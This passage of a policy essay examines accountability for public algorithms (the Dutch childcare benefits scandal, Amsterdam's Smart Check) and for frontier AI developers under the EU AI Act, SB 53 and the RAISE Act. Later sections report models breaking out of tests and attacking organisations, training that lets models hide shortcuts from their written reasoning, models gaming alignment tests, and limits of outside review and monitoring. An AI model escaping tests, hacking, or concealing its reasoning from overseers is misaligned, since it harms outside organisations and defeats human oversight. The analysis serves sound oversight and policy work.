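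According to an article archived by the AI Incident Database, the policy pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, and more than a thousand children went into foster care. That count doesn't show how many of the children would have stayed at home without their parents' debts.

Nationality entered the system because staff recorded and used it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model had a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, and learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. The authority also kept data on Dutch citizens' second nationality that it didn't need to assess claims, and used nationality to search for organised fraud. The Parliament Magazine, citing a 2020 parliamentary report, goes further and says that civil servants manipulated the model to give higher scores to foreign, single and low-income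 parents.

The authority says it stopped using dual nationality in the model in October 2018 and had deleted the data by mid-2020. Those changes did not help parents who already had to repay thousands of euros. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) explains that other inputs can stand in for nationality, such as a postcode in an area where many immigrants live.

### Dutch courts, journalists and parliament

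Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors didn't follow her advice. Parents also went to court, but judges who accepted the all-or-nothing rule could confirm that a demand was lawful without asking whether it was proportionate.

A childcare provider could see a pattern that no single parent could see. A daycare centre in Almere noticed that half its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven learned that a tax official was keeping records on parents with dual nationality. Both went to the data protection authority, which began an investigation. RTL Nieuws and Trouw made it public in May 2019, according to DutchNews.nl (2019).

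The regulator fined the finance ministry €2.75 million in 2021 over the nationality data. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports that it imposed another €3.7 million in 2022 for a blacklist of 270,000 people whom the tax office suspected of fraud. An internal investigation had found that staff were told to treat nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud. But fining a ministry is a weak sanction because, as a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons points out, taxpayers fund the fine and the money returns to the general budget that finances the tax authority.

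Parliament imposed a heavier political penalty. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, parliament itself and the administrative courts. The cabinet resigned the following month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that something similar could happen again.

The government has been slow to compensate the parents. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000 and can claim more if they lost more. Palmen, who now runs the recovery programme as a junior minister, told parliament in September 2026 that it might miss its target of offering a settlement by the end of 2027 to everyone entitled to extra compensation. Four out of five parents choose a foundation that listens to their story before it calculates their losses. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel,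 Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), the foundation completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675. The ministry's online service can make an offer within a month, about three times as fast, but few parents use it.

The newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported in June 2026 that the ministry had also wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and compensated them. The ministry isn't asking for the money back. Senior officials and politicians ignored several internal warnings about this, and real victims waited longer as a result, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

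On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague extended the state's liability to harm suffered by the children of one affected parent, Blik op nieuws reports in *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The ruling concerns one family, but members of parliament have already asked the government about it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted software to pick out social assistance applications that needed investigation, without repeating this history. The Dutch government's algorithm register described the result, Smart Check, while the city was still testing it. The model learned from past applications and used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. An employee would examine every application it flagged. The city had tested it for bias by age, nationality, country of birth and other characteristics, and said it would decide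 after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

The city consulted outsiders too. The Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, opposed the project.

According to Mark, in *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the first version of the model unfairly targeted migrants and men in testing. The city retrained it after reweighting the data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. When the city tried the revised model on real applications, it unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women instead. Mark, a conference speaker, gives no figures, but a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund confirms that a bias against women remained in the live pilot. The city scrapped the system after the pilot.

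Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw later asked for the records. The city gave them several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed real applicants, so they could test the city's account. MIT Technology Review (2025) reports that the pilot system was neither fair nor effective.

Rotterdam told reporters that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

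### Two readings of the pilot

Amsterdam's supporters can say accountability worked. The city said in advance what it would evaluate, measured how the system treated different groups, and stopped when the results were bad. It also gave critics the evidence they needed to judge it. Smart Check never got beyond a pilot, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years. If a city loses public trust whenever it publishes a failure, it will be tempted to publish less.

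Critics can reply that the city should never have built the system. The Participation Council had objected before the city tested it on real applicants. Past applications are also poor training data for detecting fraud, because officials find more problems among the people they investigate most. If officials used to scrutinize migrants more closely, the model may learn to do the same. Correcting how the model treats one group can also make it treat another worse, as the pilot results suggest. NL Times (2026) reported that in May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

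The strength of this objection depends on how the city would otherwise choose whom to investigate. Its staff may be biased too, and ending the pilot wouldn't change that. A fair comparison would measure how often staff and software each flag innocent applicants from each group. Random checks would treat groups more equally but would also send investigators to many more innocent people.

Both readings can be right, since a city can handle a bad idea responsibly. One pilot doesn't prove that every such system will fail. But Amsterdam had spent years on the project and followed the recommended practices, so an agency with less time and money should have to show why it expects to do better. The pilot also provides little evidence about what happens when an agency wants to continue despite bad results, because nobody had to force Amsterdam to stop.

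### What could have stopped them earlier

All three agencies had people who could see problems. They differed in whether those people could make anyone act.

| Condition | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice reaches those who decide | Officials left it out of the Cabinet paper | Superiors didn't follow a lawyer's 2017 advice | No legal warning is known |
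| Appeals change more than one case | Rulings stayed private | The highest court upheld the harsh rule until 2019 | The pilot ended first |
| Journalists can get evidence | Many documents emerged only through the Royal Commission | Childcare providers helped to expose the pattern | The city released models and data |
| Officials can report problems | Concerns went unspoken or unheard | Managers ignored internal warnings | The city acted on its own bad results |

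Lawyers need a way to get their advice to decision-makers without relying on the people who want the project. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on this go to Cabinet with the proposal. Under that rule, officials could not have hidden their legal problem by deleting the word "averaging". An impact assessment would not have been enough, because the same officials could have left the problem out of that too.

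Australia has also replaced its tribunal. As Kyrou explains, the new one must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. The president can send an important case to a senior panel, whose ruling other members normally have to consider in similar cases. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend. Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal when he gave this account, thinks these powers would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017. He accepts that the department could still have avoided a panel ruling, for example by dropping the debt in the case the president chose.

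The Dutch case shows a danger in giving appeals more force. For years, the Council of State's rulings made it harder for other parents to win later cases. A tribunal whose rulings affect later cases therefore needs to hear how a rule affects many families, for example from childcare providers or legal aid lawyers, and must be willing to reconsider its earlier rulings.

Journalists need more than a public description of the system. Averaging was already controversial in 2016, and critics could explain why it was wrong, but they didn't have the legal advice or the unpublished rulings. An algorithm register would not have given them either. The Royal Commission recommended that government departments make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider creating a body to audit those decisions. Such a body could have compared a sample of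 averaged debts with payslips, as the department had done in 2014.

Officials also need to be able to report faults to someone outside their chain of command. The Royal Commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to raise concerns, and a legal duty for officials to help the Ombudsman with investigations. After the corruption findings, campaigners called for stronger protection for whistleblowers. A duty to cooperate might have discouraged Wilson from misleading the Ombudsman, but frontline staff still need to know that they won't lose their jobs for reporting a fault.

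None of these measures forces an agency to stop using a method while its legality is disputed, but a government could add a rule that does. For example, once a tribunal had rejected the same method in ten cases, the agency would have to suspend every debt based on it until a court ruled. Some people who owed money would repay it later than they should. But the tribunal questioned averaging in about four-fifths of the decisions Kyrou counts, and under this rule the department would have had to defend averaging in public or stop using it.

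## Holding developers of general-purpose models to account

The officials behind Robodebt knew which decisions their software made because they had commissioned it for one job. A company that trains a large language model can't list the decisions the model will affect, because vendors may use the same model to score CVs, summarise patients' notes and answer questions about tax. If the garden-centre chain's next screening tool runs on such a model, the developer won't know if the tool rejects Leila, and the chain won't be able to inspect the model.

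A third firm, which *LAAF* calls the integrator, often sits between the provider and the deployer. It writes the model's instructions and connects the model to documents and other software. The provider can update the model after release and the integrator can rewrite the instructions, so the system a regulator inspects may be different a week later.

Setting a standard for the model itself is also hard. *LAAF* cites a proof that a model whose probabilities match its training data must invent facts at a minimum rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in that data. A forum therefore can't demand a model that never states a falsehood. It could set an acceptable error rate, but one invented fact in a hundred may be tolerable in film recommendations and dangerous in drug doses, and the developer doesn't know which of these its customers will ask for. Legislators have mostly required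 developers instead to give an account of how they manage the most serious dangers a model could pose in any use.

### The European Commission's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models answer to the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but those for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must document how they built and tested a model, and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

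For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to take these steps:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
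4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...".

The Commission can also impose a fine for refusing access or supplying false information. When X didn't produce a risk assessment for its auditor under the Digital Services Act, the auditor could only record the failure. A developer that did the same to the Commission would risk a fine of 3% of its turnover.

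A company that builds a product on the model can complain to the AI Office about the developer, but the Act gives no matching right to people like Leila, whom the product is used to judge. They have to pursue the employer or the vendor.

### Two companies under questioning

The Commission may soon use these powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of the rules.

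*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission wants to know more about the breaches and whether they affected any EU-based organisations. As of 6 December, it said it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

Anthropic has published its own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company had told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the batch in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models.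 Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

The fourth incident came to light because an outsider was going to look at the files. The larger search is reassuring, but Anthropic relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and outsiders can't repeat the search without the same access. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the faulty set-up explained the incidents better than any bad aims on Claude's part, but it later had to correct this account too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

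The Commission's biggest obstacle may be the scope of the AI Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could treat them as a failure of risk assessment. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the companies can argue that they had planned a simulation. The Commission can respond that the hacked organisations were real. If the companies win this argument, the Act will offer little protection from models that cause harm before release.

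### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Two American states require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Both laws apply mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 |
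| Main public document | A safety framework, plus a report with each new model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

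These laws have more force than a voluntary framework because a developer that publishes a promise and breaks it can end up in court. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. But developers write the promises themselves, and the risk of going to court gives them a reason to promise little. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, accuses Anthropic of adding a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its existing safety policy and has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed flexibility.

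The definition of an incident is also narrow. In California, a developer that loses control of a model must report it if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that hacks three companies and injures nobody may not qualify. Neither state requires an independent audit. The penalties are also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company above the revenue threshold. Because the computing threshold counts operations, a developer that learns to train more efficiently could build an equally dangerous model and stay below it.

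Congress could still override both laws. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have displaced so much state law. Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it ("Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash", The Next Web, October 2026). Amodei points out that Anthropic supported SB 53 when that was politically risky, and says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

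### A review by invitation

Since neither state requires developers to admit an auditor, most outside scrutiny happens only when a developer invites it. Anthropic invited METR to review the account in its *Risk Report* (2026) of misalignment, in which models act on aims their developers didn't intend. The account rests on eight claims. According to these, Anthropic's models probably can't do much harm unnoticed, their training probably hasn't produced severe hidden misalignment, and safeguards would probably limit the damage if it had. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

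In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the training. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because it might not extend to the next model.

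The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't check this judgement because the examples are still secret.

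Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither. The reviewers say they made small changes after Anthropic commented but did not change any conclusions. However, the reviewers had no right to demand transcripts or question employees, and Anthropic had no duty to fix what they found inadequate.

An invited review can have some effect without such powers. In May 2026, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR published an updated review together with the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's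 own early warning threshold. Because this disagreement is public and specific, a regulator can ask about it.

By the time METR published that review in November 2026, Anthropic had given it much more access. Six researchers work with company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Under the terms described in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can no longer veto publication. It can redact certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

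More access also gave METR more information that it couldn't publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it means.

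Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. His objection doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's report is evidence against the idea that it writes what Anthropic wants to hear. But he is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement when it chooses.

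### Why a model's reasons are weak evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. They generate this reasoning in the same way as the rest of their text, so training could change the written reasoning without changing the model's decisions. If a model writes that it rejected Leila "because of limited recent experience", a reviewer can't be sure that this is how it made the decision.

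If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell which has happened. A forum should therefore ask whether the developer ever rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The answer can't be found in the reasoning alone, so it belongs in the documents that the Commission can demand.

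Instructions can change a model's stated reasons too. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on 100 dilemmas. In some, software working for a personnel department discovers that an unqualified person got a job through favouritism, and must choose between keeping quiet and telling the applicant who lost out. The researchers gave some versions of each model extra training on rules that justified cheating. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, which users usually don't see.

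Two researchers classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had produced them. These are the results for one of the models, LLaMA:

| Version of the model | System prompt | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Safety rules (40%) or moral principles (40%) |
| Trained to break norms | None | Self-interest (85%) |
| Trained to break norms | Stressed honesty and fairness | Moral principles (100%) |
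| Original | Encouraged breaking norms | Self-interest (85%) |

Each combination had only about 20 responses, so 85% means roughly 17. The extra training had a weaker effect on the second model, and the third often gave incoherent reasons. But the prompt that stressed honesty removed the self-interested reasons from the LLaMA version that had learned to cheat. An auditor who tested it only with that prompt would have missed what the extra training had done.

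The versions trained to break norms also scored highest for stating a clear position and acting on it, although for LLaMA the lead over the original was negligible. Clear, consistent excuses are harder to challenge than muddled ones, which make it easier for readers to see that something is wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues still want companies to log the reasons models give for their choices, because these can help trace a model's behaviour to its training data. They argue that a forum judges the account an actor offers, not its hidden thoughts. This works for a minister, whom parliament can question again and punish for lying, but nobody can punish a model, and the firm that presents the model's reasons to a court may not know whether they are true. The study measured what kinds of reasons the models gave, not whether those reasons caused their choices.

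A forum can test whether a stated reason is true. If the reason the software gives for rejecting Leila is limited recent experience, the employer can resubmit her CV without the two-year gap, and then with the gap but a more recent job. If only removing the gap changes the result, the stated reason was wrong. The employer should run each version several times, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

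### Licensed auditors and a right of access

Critics of invited reviews want outside review to be mandatory. A public body would license auditors who had shown competence and independence, and the law would give them access that the developer couldn't withdraw. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its examiners and that the government backs their demands. Licensing would make AI auditors more like bank examiners.

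One objection is that disclosure can weaken security. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Each extra person with access is also someone a spy could bribe or hack. These risks are a strong argument against publishing a model's design, but a weaker one against letting auditors see it on the developer's premises, as METR's researchers now do. A developer can also cite security to hide something embarrassing. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in CK's case by having an authority or a court decide what was a trade secret. An AI regulator could rule on redactions in the same way.

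A stronger objection is that audits are expensive. If auditors spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search, they would need about 77 years of full-time work, or nearly 13 years for a team of six. They would have to read a sample and use software to review the rest, perhaps even the model they were auditing. The results would be more credible if they used another developer's model and planted some known incidents to check whether it found them. A law could exempt small developers by setting a revenue threshold, as California and New York do, though a small company can also build a dangerous model.

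The last common objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its overseers. Few people understand these models well enough to audit them, and many of those have worked for the developers, hope to, or have friends there. If the same people write the licensing exam, it may favour methods that the largest companies already use and keep out newcomers who might challenge them. But evaluators picked by the developer are at least as easy to capture. The regulator could reduce the risk by assigning auditors to developers, paying the auditors from a levy and making them wait before joining a company they have audited. Anthropic's leaked bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web.

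*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the more basic problem that auditors need something definite to verify. Companies don't make standardised claims about whether people could lose control of an AI system, and nobody has a settled method of measuring that risk. A model may do well on an alignment test only because training taught it to game such tests. A licence might then give official approval to an auditor's guess, much as the forensic standard let laboratories comply without finding the limits of their DNA software. Cotra would rather companies published the evidence so that researchers can debate it and develop standards.

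Her point is a good reason to delay licensing, but not a right of access. Legislators can give a regulator's experts the right to read internal reports and transcripts before anyone agrees on a pass mark, and the EU has already done so for cases that the Commission chooses to evaluate. Cotra's remedy also needs this right, because a developer that controls the evidence can redact most of it, as METR found in November. The law should also require developers to respond to the experts' findings. After a finding like "far from adequate", a developer could have 60 days to supply better evidence or limit its internal use of the model, and the regulator could fine it if it did neither.
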